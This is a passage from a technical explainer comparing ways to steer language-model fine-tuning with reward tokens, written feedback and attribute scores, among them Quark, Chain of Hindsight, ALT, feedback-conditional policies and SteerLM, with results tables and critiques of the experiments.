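The version that samples only from the original model is close to ordinary conditional SFT, because the quality of its data never improves. It still lowered average maximum toxicity to 0.291, so labels alone account for much of the reduction. Sampling with the highest reward token and training on the results lowered it to 0.194. The difference is larger in the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, which was 18.3% without the updated samples and 3.5% with them. Sampling with random reward tokens improved average maximum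 toxicity little, so the new samples need to come from the part of the model's distribution that already scores well.

Training on the best quantile alone gave the lowest toxicity, but diversity fell sharply and perplexity rose by more than 70%. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a narrow set of texts. The mediocre and bad samples thus help keep the language varied, which supports labelling samples by reward rather than discarding the low-scoring ones when a model trains on its own output.

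In the bottom row of the table, where the model trains only on the best quantile, removing the reward token raised toxicity from 0.115 to 0.263. This is harder to explain, because the token is the same in every training example and so carries no information about quality. Lu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the tokens are useful, but do not explain why a constant token should matter so much.

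The KL penalty had a surprisingly small effect. Without it, toxicity was 0.192 and perplexity 13.29, compared with 0.194 and 12.72 with it. A cruder penalty, estimated from single tokens, was worse than none, with a perplexity of 13.86. Raising β made the text more fluent and slightly more toxic. The penalty may matter more in other set-ups. Abadal Lloret and colleagues used a similar loop with words as labels and found that on the toxicity task they needed the penalty to stop the model from writing harmless gibberish. They dropped it for summarization and dialogue, where training began from a fine-tuned model instead of a pretrained one.

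With the number of training steps fixed, more rounds of sampling also lowered toxicity and increased diversity. Perplexity first fell and then rose, perhaps because a larger pool initially reduces overfitting, while stronger optimisation later begins to damage the language.

Toxicity fell during training even when the model received the worst token, because tokens are assigned by rank and the bottom fifth of a much-improved pool is less toxic than the bottom fifth of the first one. The worst token still produced the most toxic text, which creates a risk if a developer publishes the model. Lu and colleagues propose deleting the embeddings of the low-reward tokens, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model, before release so that users can't request those quantiles. Developers can't do this with labels written in ordinary words, because the model also uses those words for other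 purposes.

Lu and colleagues expect deletion to reduce bad behaviour but not eliminate it, though they did not test this. Deletion would protect against casual misuse, but the other weights would still contain whatever the model had learned about toxic text, so someone with access to them could probably train a replacement token.

### Adding a loss term against repetition

Quark's tokens can also work alongside a preference term. Small language models often repeat themselves, especially with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Lu and colleagues took the smallest GPT-2 after ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles and trained it further with Quark. They used eight quantiles and a reward for varied wording. If rep-n is the percentage of n-word sequences in a text that duplicate an earlier one, the reward is

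(1 − rep-2/100) × (1 − rep-3/100) × (1 − rep-4/100)

They also tried adding an unlikelihood term, which contributes −log(1 − p(c)) to the loss for each token c that the model should avoid, here tokens that would cause repetition. The full loss then has a labelled imitation term, a KL penalty and this unlikelihood term. Human raters scored the overall quality of the results from 1 to 5.

| Method | Repeated word pairs | Repeated three-word sequences | Human rating |
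|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.2% | 65.2% | 1.96 |
| Unlikelihood | 24.1% | 13.4% | 3.00 |
| Quark | 39.9% | 30.6% | 2.77 |
| Quark with unlikelihood | 18.8% | 12.1% | 3.87 |

Unlikelihood training beat Quark when each was used alone. Lu and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the unlikelihood term acts directly on the repeated tokens, while Quark uses only one score for a whole passage. But the combination did better than either, and its rating came close to the 4.07 given to real Wikipedia text. The combination probably helps because the unlikelihood term identifies which tokens to avoid, while the reward measures whether the finished passage is varied.

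The combined method made the model slightly worse at predicting human writing. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text was 28.0, compared with 24.2 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Nothing in the training rewarded consistency or truth, which also shows in the samples. Given the start of an article about a military officer, the ordinary model wrote that he was promoted to lieutenant colonel in every year from 1951 to 1963. The combined model wrote a varied and fluent biography, but it contradicted itself, giving 1953 as the year he died and 1963 as the year he married.

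### Whether Quark avoids reinforcement learning

Lu and colleagues call Quark an "online, off-policy reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm". It is online because the model being trained keeps producing new data, and off-policy because the pool also contains samples from earlier versions of the model. In their 2023 paper on adapters, Lu and colleagues list it beside PPO as an RL method.

Each individual training step in Quark is supervised learning. Quark uses no critic and no policy gradient, the reinforcement learning update that raises or lowers a sample's probability in proportion to how much better or worse it scored than expected. It only trains the model to imitate samples, and it uses the reward only to rank them, so replacing every reward with its square root would change nothing. This makes training insensitive to the scale of the reward and to a few extreme scores, but it discards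 information, since a barely better answer and a far better one can receive the same token.

Quark therefore avoids the reinforcement learning update, but it still generates and scores new text throughout training. It is an alternative to RLHF for developers who object that PPO is unstable and needs a critic. It is much less useful to those who want to avoid the repeated generation and scoring, or who have human judgments on a fixed set of answers and no automatic scorer. Developers without a scorer could train a reward model first, but they would then have rebuilt most of RLHF.

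Reward tokens have since been used within reinforcement learning. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) adds them to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all the answers succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The researchers first used SFT to teach a model a high-reward token from successful attempts at tasks with software tools and a low-reward token from failed ones. During GRPO they then chose one of the two tokens at random for each attempt, so that the groups contained both good and bad attempts.

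Random reward tokens worked badly in Quark, which samples mainly to find better text to imitate. GRPO can use bad samples because its update also lowers the probability of samples that score below average.

Ordinary SFT followed by GRPO solved 48.75% of the test tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Adding reward tokens to SFT raised this to 73.75%, and using them in GRPO as well raised it to 85%. The corresponding figures for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were 35%, 46.25% and 48.75%. These percentages imply a test of only 80 tasks, so the last gain for Llama amounts to two more tasks solved. For both models, using the tokens in GRPO without first teaching them in SFT did not help.

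## Feedback written in words: Chain of Hindsight and its successors

Unlike Quark's reward tokens, words such as "good" and "nontoxic" already mean something to a pretrained model, so it should need less data to learn them as labels. A sentence can also hold more information than a rank. For example, "correct but too long" describes two qualities separately, while a single score would combine them. There is fairly good evidence that words work better than new tokens, but much less evidence that detailed criticism works better than a short verbal label.

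### A bad answer and a good answer in one sequence

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, turned each preference pair into a single text that contains both answers, each introduced by a few words of judgment. With the earlier question about Australia, a training sequence would look like this:

| Part of the sequence | Counts towards the loss |
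|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | No |
| A bad answer is: | No |
| It is Sydney. | Yes |
| A good answer is: | No |
| It is Canberra. | Yes |

The loss for the sequence is

L = −log p(y⁻ | x, bad) − log p(y⁺ | x, bad, y⁻, good)

The first term is ordinary conditional SFT. In the second, the model's context includes the rejected answer while it learns to write the chosen one, so it can learn from the contrast. A program picked these judgments at random from a list of templates, some specific to a task, such as "you are a helpful assistant" and "you are an unhelpful assistant" for dialogue. About half the templates put the good answer first.

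At inference, the developer adds only a positive cue, so the prompt becomes "What is the capital of Australia? Good:". The prompt contains no bad answer, so the model lacks the context that the second term trained it to use. Only the training sequences that begin with the good answer resemble this situation. Liu and colleagues' formula counts both answers in the loss, but they also write that they average the loss over the last answer. If they counted only the last answer, the model would never be trained to write a good answer directly after a prompt, so the formula is probably the correct description.

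Putting both answers in one sequence also lets the model copy from the first when predicting the second. The two answers above differ by a single word, so copying could predict most of the second. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hid a random 0% to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. They report no run without this masking, so it isn't clear how much it helped. They also mixed in ordinary pretraining text to preserve the model's general abilities. This seems to have worked, since the average score on 22 standard language tests was 40.60 before training and 40.95 after.

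### What the human comparisons found

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on three public datasets of human comparisons covering answers to questions, dialogues and summaries of Reddit posts. They hired 75 people to compare its output with that of other models. The labelers judged summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage, and dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average percentage of comparisons each side won. The rest were ties.

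| Compared with | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight | Summaries: other model | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight | Dialogue: other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 57.5 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 15.2 |
| SFT | 44.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 19.1 |
| Conditional SFT | 42.3 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 22.1 |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 61.7 | 21.4 | 56.0 | 13.9 |
| RLHF | 45.3 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 23.4 |

Conditional SFT is the most informative baseline because it also trains on labeled good and bad answers but shows the model one answer at a time. Chain of Hindsight won about 59% of the summary comparisons against it that were not ties, a moderate advantage. SFT with an unlikelihood term, which directly lowers the probability of rejected answers, lost to Chain of Hindsight by more than the untrained model did.

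The dialogue test used existing dialogues rather than live conversation. The researchers replaced each assistant turn with new output, so the human turns that followed were still replies to the original assistant turns. This is a reasonable way to save money, but it can't show how a model handles replies to its own answers.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their method substantially outperforms RLHF, but that depends on the quality of their RLHF model, which seems to have been weak. On summaries, Chain of Hindsight beat RLHF by 14.5 percentage points and plain SFT by 15.8, so their RLHF model was probably not much better than SFT. It may even have been worse than conditional SFT, which Chain of Hindsight beat by 12.7 points. Later results from Abadal Lloret and colleagues, who also used GPT-J and Reddit posts, suggest that PPO can do better. With GPT-4 as the judge, one of their models was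 level with SFT but won only 33% of comparisons against a publicly available PPO model. PPO's summaries were about twice as long, which may have helped it, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Liu and colleagues could have got better results from PPO, although they did tune it.

On dialogue, the paper's RLHF model was clearly better than SFT but only slightly better than conditional SFT. The experiment is therefore good evidence for placing the two answers together, but only weak evidence for replacing RLHF.

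The method also needs a fairly capable model. In summarization tests, the smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with SFT, and the advantage appeared only as model size increased. This makes sense because the method relies on the model's ability to understand a verbal label and compare two texts.

Richer wording added little. When labelers compared the full method with a version that used only plain good and bad labels, they called 74.3% of the comparisons ties, preferred the full method in 15.1%, and preferred the plain version in 10.6%. (The paper's text gives 14.1% and 11.6%, but the difference is small either way.) This is not surprising, because every template conveys only which of the two answers people preferred. None of them explains what was wrong with a particular answer, so the experiment did not test whether real criticism helps.

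As the training format would suggest, the trained model could improve its own summaries when asked. Its second attempt was better than its first, and its third was better again, whereas the RLHF model's summaries did not improve.

### Words in place of Quark's tokens

Chain of Hindsight learns from a fixed dataset, whereas ALT ("alignment with textual feedback"), by Abadal Lloret and colleagues, combines verbal labels with Quark's loop of sampling, scoring and retraining. In their toxicity experiment, the five reward tokens became "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". For summaries, the labels ran from "Horrible" to "Excellent". A reward model still assigned every label, so the words held no more information about an answer than Quark's tokens did. Any improvement should come from what the language model had already learned about the words' meanings.

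On the toxicity prompts, ALT's average maximum toxicity was 0.082, compared with 0.148 for Quark, and their text was equally fluent. The comparison is not quite fair because the test used the late-2023 version of the Perspective API, which ALT, but not Quark, had trained with. ALT's reported 62% reduction relative to PPO is even less reliable, because PPO's score was taken from the original Quark paper and not recalculated.

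The summary experiment is a cleaner test because the researchers trained both methods themselves, starting from the same fine-tuned GPT-J and using the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared the two methods' summaries of 1,000 test posts with summaries from the public PPO model.

| Model | Average reward | Average length (tokens) | Wins against PPO | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.89 | 31 | not tested | not given |
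| PPO | 3.38 | 68 | | 116,000 |
| Quark variant | 3.52 | 49 | 36% | 19,000 |
| ALT | 3.58 | 46 | 50% | 19,000 |

The comparison of ALT with Quark is the best evidence that words work better than tokens. ALT reached a high reward in fewer rounds than Quark. Their scores from the reward model were nearly the same, but ALT scored higher when GPT-4 was the judge. Length can't explain that difference, because ALT's summaries were slightly shorter than Quark's. On 100 news articles, a kind of text that neither method had trained on, ALT's win rate against PPO was 48% and Quark's was 40%.

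ALT's 50% win rate against PPO is a tie. It may understate ALT's quality, since GPT-4 tends to favour longer text and PPO's summaries were much longer. The claim that ALT needs only about 20% of PPO's training samples is more doubtful, because it counts prompts rather than generated summaries. ALT generated 96 summaries for each prompt, or about 1.8 million in total, and trained on ten of every 96. Without knowing how many summaries PPO generated, we cannot tell which method used less compute.

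For dialogue, Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced the reward model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which chose one of four descriptions for each answer, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". After 20 rounds of training, a model with 2.8 billion parameters gave 49% more answers in the best category and half as many harmful ones. It performed about as well as a public DPO model, with fewer harmful answers, and better than a SteerLM-style version trained on the same judgments written as numbers. As in Korbak and colleagues' experiments, the same judge labelled the training data and graded the results.

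### Why free-form feedback failed

Because a fixed list of labels leaves out most of what a critic could say, Abadal Lloret and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with free-form feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each summary, the model wrote an analysis, a comment of no more than ten words and a score out of three. Only the comment went into the prompt. A typical comment was "Lacks coverage and context, but accurately captures the main issue." They used the scores to balance the training examples and to find positive comments to request in the next round.

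After six rounds and 12,000 prompts, the model had not improved on the SFT model it started from. Its average reward was 2.82, slightly below the SFT model's 2.89. GPT-4 preferred the new summaries to the SFT model's in 51% of comparisons, which is no better than chance.

The researchers' main explanation is that GPT-3.5-Turbo was unreliable. It sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, although it was more consistent when it had to choose from a list. A comment such as "accurate and concise", like the "good" token, can't improve the output if every summary is equally likely to receive it. More detailed comments therefore help only if they depend on the details of the summary.

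Abadal Lloret and colleagues also suggest that longer feedback may be too much for small models with limited context. That seems less likely here, since the comments were only ten words long. Another possible cause is that the summary labels that worked ranked each summary against others of the same post, while GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each one alone, so its comments could reflect how easy the post was to summarise. This can't be the full explanation, because the dialogue answers were also labelled one at a time, and those labels worked.

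### Feedback-conditional policies

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried free-form feedback again in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, with a better critic and a different kind of task. They call a model trained this way a feedback-conditional policy (FCP). Its target is the distribution described earlier for the "good" token, except that the label is a whole comment. Conditioning on a positive comment therefore also corresponds to RLHF's KL-penalised objective with β = 1.

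Training has two stages. In the first, the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B writes eight answers to each problem. The researchers keep one right and one wrong answer from each problem that has both. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, writes a comment on each answer. Qwen2.5-7B then trains on the answers with the usual SFT loss, with each answer's comment placed before the problem.

The second stage resembles Quark. The researchers draw a positive comment from a pool, place it before a new problem and have the model write four answers. GPT-5-nano comments on each answer, and the model trains on the answer with this new comment in place of the positive one. If the positive comment described a correct and clear solution but the answer was wrong, the model learns to associate that answer with a comment that calls it wrong instead of with praise.

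Luo and colleagues compared FCP with two methods that use numerical judgments. Rejection sampling fine-tuning is SFT on the model's own correct answers. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, used scores from the same GPT-5-nano. The results are average accuracy on five mathematics tests and three general reasoning tests.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
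| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| SFT on correct answers | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| FCP, first stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| SFT on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The first stage alone is conditional SFT, and it did slightly worse than discarding the wrong answers. As with Quark, most of the improvement in mathematics came from new samples. With both stages, FCP performed as well as GRPO. Its 0.3-point lead in mathematics means little, because varying the number of updates per round moved FCP's own average from 35.3 to 38.7.

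The model learned what the comments meant. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, it solved 68.5% when the prompt contained a fully positive comment and 17.1% when the comment called the answer incoherent and incomplete. The pretrained model had solved 63.8%. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen scored about 77% whichever comment it received. Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that a model can learn from bad answers without becoming worse when asked for good ones.

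Because the model follows comments so closely, a detailed comment can reinforce preferences that the developer never meant to reinforce. Many positive comments praised answers for being concise, and in the second stage the model's answers became shorter with every round until training grew unstable. Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length from the pool.

FCP only partly overcomes ALT's failure. It shows that written comments can train a model about as well as scores, but under much easier conditions. GPT-5-nano had the correct final answer when it wrote its comments, so they were bound to be more reliable than GPT-3.5-Turbo's opinions about summaries. Although the loss contains no scalar reward, the procedure still needed a correctness check to select the first-stage answers and numerical scores to identify positive comments. All the main tests had definite right answers, so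 they don't show whether free-form feedback would now work for summaries or dialogue.

They also don't show how much the extra detail contributed. Most of the benefit could have come from whether a comment called the answer correct, in which case the labels "correct" and "incorrect" might have worked equally well. Luo and colleagues did not make that comparison, but they did test vaguer comments like those of ordinary users, such as "I'm satisfied with the final result." With these comments, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 35.3 to 32.8, still well above the original 27.0. But GPT-5-nano had again seen the right answer before writing them, and real users often haven't seen it when they comment.

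Cui and colleagues made the more direct comparison, although in continued pretraining rather than SFT. They trained one version of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with labels from "low" to "high" and another with written critiques of one or two sentences. Averaged over eight tests, the model scored 53.1 with labels and 55.7 with critiques, compared with 49.6 when trained without either. Almost all of the critiques' advantage came from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where the model scored 59.5 with critiques and 41.2 with labels. On the other seven tests, it averaged 55.2 with critiques and 54.7 with labels. Critiques were better on one coding test and worse on MATH, a harder mathematics test. So far, detailed comments have not shown a consistent advantage over feedback of a few words.

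### Using feedback only during training

Chain of Hindsight, ALT and FCP use feedback as a description of the answer to write, and the developer has to supply praise with every prompt. Much of the work in 2026 instead uses feedback as advice on an answer the model has already written. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data for feedback-conditioned models as consisting of a prompt, a critique of a first answer and a revised answer. ALT and FCP don't fit this description because they need no revision, but several newer methods come close to it. These methods aim to make the first answer as good as the revised one, so that users don't have to give feedback.

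Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do this without generating a revision. In one of their examples, a model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and its code includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." The researchers put this feedback in the prompt and have the same model recalculate the probability of each token in its original code. The probabilities fall mainly where the mistake is. Writing f for the feedback, the loss is

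L = Σ KL( π(· | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_1 … y_(t−1)) )

Each update changes only the model without the feedback, moving its predictions towards those of the model that has it. A single score for the whole program would not identify which tokens to change. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Larger models gained more, which again suggests that a model must already be good at understanding feedback to learn from it.

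In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model answer, receive a critique and revise its answer. Training then makes the revision more or less likely as a response to the original prompt. Each revision's weight is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts were correct, a correct revision gets a weight of 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Subtracting the average reward of the revisions instead would bring back GRPO's problem that all weights are zero when every answer in a group succeeds.

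Song and colleagues also tried plain SFT on the correct revisions. It did worse than methods that subtract an average, because the model then learns nothing from wrong revisions. In a second method, the model also learns to predict the critique. Predicting critiques can't replace training on answers, at least when the comments are brief. When Luo and colleagues trained a model only to write GPT-5-nano's comments, its average mathematics score fell from 27.0 to 9.1.

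*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) similarly trains the model both to answer well without feedback and to make better use of feedback when it is given. But a model that does better with feedback is not necessarily a good teacher. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026), existing methods of this kind don't guarantee that each update raises the reward, and adjusting tokens one at a time can miss the later effects of an early decision. The paper proposes a different loss that comes with such a guarantee.

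These methods make better use of free-form feedback than ALT did, but they are reinforcement learning methods that sample new answers throughout training. Their feedback is also often exact, such as a program's error message. Creative writing, which has no correct answer to check against, is the closest of their tasks to the kind on which ALT failed. Both of Song and colleagues' methods did better on creative writing than GRPO without critiques, though they used a numerical reward as well as the written feedback.

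## Scores for several qualities in the prompt: SteerLM

Free-form comments can describe several qualities of an answer, but they have worked as labels only when the critic was reliable. A fixed list of numerical scores also covers several qualities and is easier to produce consistently. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) put such a list before every answer in the training data. They wanted to replace RLHF with plain SFT and to let users adjust qualities such as humour. RLHF usually combines the qualities people like into one reward, which users can't change after training.

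### The four steps

The first step is to train a scorer. The researchers used Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human ratings for 13 attributes. They kept seven: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. They converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9 and wrote the numbers out as a string v. The scorer is itself a language model, and it learns to write this string after reading a prompt x and an answer y:

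L_scorer = −Σ log p(v_t | x, y, v_1 … v_(t−1))

In the second step, the researchers used the scorer to annotate the training data, and they kept the bad answers in it. The scorer's ratings replaced the human ratings in Open Assistant, which were noisy because some volunteers misread the instructions and some were stricter than others. The scorer also rated the 348,600 conversations in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preference pairs, which has no attribute ratings.

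The third step is conditional SFT with the scores as the label.

The optional fourth step resembles one round of Quark. The researchers listed every combination of scores in the data that included a quality score of 9, picked combinations at random from this list, and had the model write answers to match. The scorer rated these answers, and the researchers trained the model on them with those ratings in place of the requested scores.

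### A formatted example

NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a tutorial for developers, uses a later version with nine scores from 0 to 4. In that format, a training example could look like this:

| Part | Text | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction | A description of a helpful and polite assistant | No |
| Question | What is the capital of Australia? | No |
| Scores | quality:4,toxicity:0,humor:0,creativity:0,helpfulness:3,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:0,verbosity:0 | No |
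| Answer | It is Canberra. | Yes |

Special tokens mark where each part begins. In the original version, the scorer trained on text in nearly the same format, but with the scores after the answer.

At inference, the user writes the scores in their program as a short list of names and values. To get a longer answer about Canberra, the user changes verbosity from 0 to 4 and sends the question again, without retraining the model. The scores come directly before the answer, so the user can choose different ones for each turn of a conversation.

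### The original evaluation

Dong and colleagues trained a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model and tested it on 80 questions. GPT-4 graded its answers and ChatGPT-3.5's side by side, each out of ten. The researchers set the requested scores to 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for every other attribute. SteerLM's total was 104.2% of ChatGPT's. Guanaco, a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on the top-rated Open Assistant answers, reached 102.4%.

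This is weak evidence that SteerLM can replace RLHF. The only open RLHF model in the comparison scored 94.2%, while its SFT counterpart scored 93.2%, so RLHF had barely helped it. Twelve volunteers also ranked the answers from the top three models, and their rankings implied that SteerLM would beat ChatGPT 59% of the time. But the 95% confidence intervals for the two models' ratings overlap widely, and SteerLM's answers were 60% longer.

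The researchers also added the components one at a time:

| Version of the model | Score relative to ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| SFT on all of Open Assistant, without scores | 79.7% |
| With human scores | 96.2% |
| With only the 3,400 answers that people rated highest for quality | 98.1% |
| With scores from the scorer | 102.7% |
| With more data | 103.7% |
| With retraining on its own samples | 104.2% |

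The scores account for most of the improvement, but plain SFT on a dataset full of bad answers is an easy baseline to beat. Dong and colleagues did not train the same model on only the good answers without scores, which would have shown whether labelling is better than filtering. Their results suggest that filtering helps even with labels, because training on the 3,400 best answers worked slightly better than training on the whole dataset. Replacing human scores with predicted ones also improved the results, which fits the earlier point that labels help more when they are accurate.

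The model followed some of the scores only loosely. On 100 human-written prompts meant to provoke bad answers, raising the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 increased the average toxicity score only from 0.063 to 0.104, out of a maximum of 1. Humour changed abruptly with the requested score. When asked for a joke, the model told one with humour set to 9, but said it didn't know any with humour at 6 or below.

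### HelpSteer and the Llama 2 replication

Open Assistant's attributes miss much of what makes an answer useful. Humour, for instance, has a slightly negative correlation with quality. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore collected 37,120 answers and had people rate each one from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last four ratings together explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness.

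They then applied SteerLM to Llama 2 70B with a few changes. The new scorer outputs numbers directly instead of writing them as text, which they found worked better. They also dropped the fourth step because it gave "minimal gains", consistent with the half-point improvement it gave in the original experiment. In practice, SteerLM is therefore usually a scorer followed by one round of conditional SFT.

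The main test was MT Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, for which GPT-4 grades the model's answers out of ten. TruthfulQA measures how much probability a model gives to true answers rather than common misconceptions.

| Model | Preference data | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 |
| DPO | HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 0.502 | 788 |
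| DPO | Open Assistant | 6.98 | 0.502 | 835 |
| RLHF with PPO | HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 0.504 | 832 |
| SteerLM | Open Assistant and HelpSteer | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |

Volunteers preferred SteerLM to the RLHF model in 62.9% of comparisons and to Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat in 57.5%. The RLHF model took five times as much computing power to train as SteerLM.

The RLHF baseline was stronger this time, but it learned from different preference data. Another result suggests that the data accounted for much of SteerLM's advantage. When Wang and colleagues left the five HelpSteer scores out of the prompt and kept only those from Open Assistant, SteerLM's MT Bench score fell to 6.90, slightly below the 6.98 for DPO on Open Assistant. The experiment shows that SteerLM with good ratings can beat RLHF with older preference pairs, but it doesn't show that SteerLM makes better use of the same judgments.

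Control over length was much better than control over toxicity. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average answer length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity had little effect, moving the estimated reading level from grade 8.5 to 9.1.

Dong and colleagues argued that ratings cost about a tenth as much as the comparisons for RLHF, because nine answers need nine ratings but form 36 pairs. This overstates the saving, since a person who ranks nine answers supplies all 36 comparisons at once. Consistent ratings were also expensive to collect. For *HelpSteer2*, a successor dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each answer. The raters scored two answers to the same prompt in succession, which made their scores more consistent. The researchers and their contractor still discarded about half of the annotations.

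### SteerLM 2.0

*HelpSteer2* also identifies a weakness in SteerLM's training, which does not force an answer to match the scores the user requests. The loss rewards the model for predicting existing answers from their scores, without checking whether an answer the model writes for a correctness of 4 would receive a 4. The optional fourth step rates the model's own answers, but it only relabels them and does not penalise the model for missing the requested scores.

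The researchers' solution, SteerLM 2.0, starts by defining the distribution the model should have. It uses the Bayes formula behind the "good" token, with a requested list of scores a as the label:

P(y | x, a) = P(a | x, y) · P(y | x) / Σ P(a | x, y′) · P(y′ | x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Here both parts of the numerator are available as separate models. An ordinary SFT model supplies P(y | x), and the scorer supplies P(a | x, y). Because the scorer outputs a single number for each quality, the researchers spread some probability over the neighbouring scores, so that a prediction of 3.2 makes a 3 most likely but leaves some chance of a 4.

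Training then minimises the KL divergence from this target to the model Q:

KL( P(y | x, a) ‖ Q(y | x, a) )

As with the SFT loss, this amounts to maximising the average of log Q(y | x, a), here over answers drawn from the target. Drawing them directly is impractical because of the sum in the denominator. SteerLM 2.0 instead samples answers from the original SteerLM model, Q₀, and corrects for the difference by giving each answer y_i the weight

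w_i = P(a | x, y_i) · P(y_i | x) / Q₀(y_i | x, a)

The method then rescales the weights for each prompt to add up to one, which removes the need for the denominator. To reduce noise in the updates, it subtracts a second set of weights, b_i = Q(y_i | x, a) / Q₀(y_i | x, a), rescaled in the same way. Each update changes the log-probability of answer y_i in proportion to w_i − b_i.

Suppose Q₀ writes three answers, and the SFT model gives each the same probability as Q₀ does. If the scorer gives the answers chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of having the requested scores, those are also the weights w. Q starts equal to Q₀, so each b is 1/3 at first. The update therefore raises the probability of the first answer with a strength of w − b ≈ 0.27, and lowers those of the second and third with strengths of 0.03 and 0.23. Once the model's relative probabilities for the three answers match the target, w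 equals b for each answer and the update is zero.

In SteerLM 2.0, the model samples ten answers per prompt, a scorer rates them, and training makes the worse ones less likely, much as in GRPO. This is no longer plain SFT on labelled text, so it loses some of the simplicity that was SteerLM's main advantage over RLHF.

### SteerLM 2.0 beside DPO and PPO

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3 70B. SteerLM, PPO and the second round of DPO used the same reward model, while the first round of DPO used the human ratings directly. AlpacaEval and Arena Hard are two more tests in which a language model judges the answers, and AlpacaEval corrects for their length.

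| Method | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| DPO, second round | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, first round | 8.24 | 0.591 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

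SteerLM 2.0 had the best MT Bench score, but on the other three tests it did no better than the SFT model. The researchers used MT Bench to help choose which version of each model to keep, so it is the least independent of the four tests. DPO was best on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard, and PPO was best on AlpacaEval, although several of these differences are within the margin of error.

None of these tests measures whether SteerLM 2.0 fixed the weakness that motivated it, because the benchmarks don't check whether answers match the requested scores. The researchers also trained it for only one combination of scores, the one they expected to give the best answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether a user who asks for a different combination would get it.

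The starting data mattered more than the choice between the two versions of SteerLM. The models in the table started from conversations written mostly by strong language models, and on that data the original SteerLM improved the MT Bench score by 0.21. On Open Assistant, whose answers vary much more in quality, it improved the score by 0.69, from 6.75 to 7.44. The variance formula for control tokens would predict this larger improvement.

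NVIDIA has since relied on preference optimisation and reinforcement learning for its open models. It trained Nemotron-4 340B Instruct (2024) with SFT, DPO and a variant of DPO that accounts for how much better the chosen answer is. For Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct (2024), it used REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Its Nemotron 3 models also go through reinforcement learning after SFT. The ratings are still useful for training reward models. NVIDIA's tutorial includes a recipe for training a reward model first on helpfulness ratings and then on preference pairs.

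### Which scores to request

A developer using a single quality label can request the best one, but with several scores the best request is less obvious. The Llama 2 version of SteerLM used the maximum score of 4 for both complexity and verbosity. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues got better answers with both at 2, because the answers in the new dataset were three times as long and more complex. What a score means depends on the training data, so a developer who changes the data has to choose the scores again.

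Some combinations of scores are also rare. A dataset may contain many very helpful answers and many completely harmless ones but few that are both, because the most harmless reply to a risky question is often a refusal. If a user requests the maximum for both, the model has to extrapolate from few examples. SteerLM's fourth step avoids this problem by requesting only combinations that already occur in the data, but this prevents it from exploring better ones.

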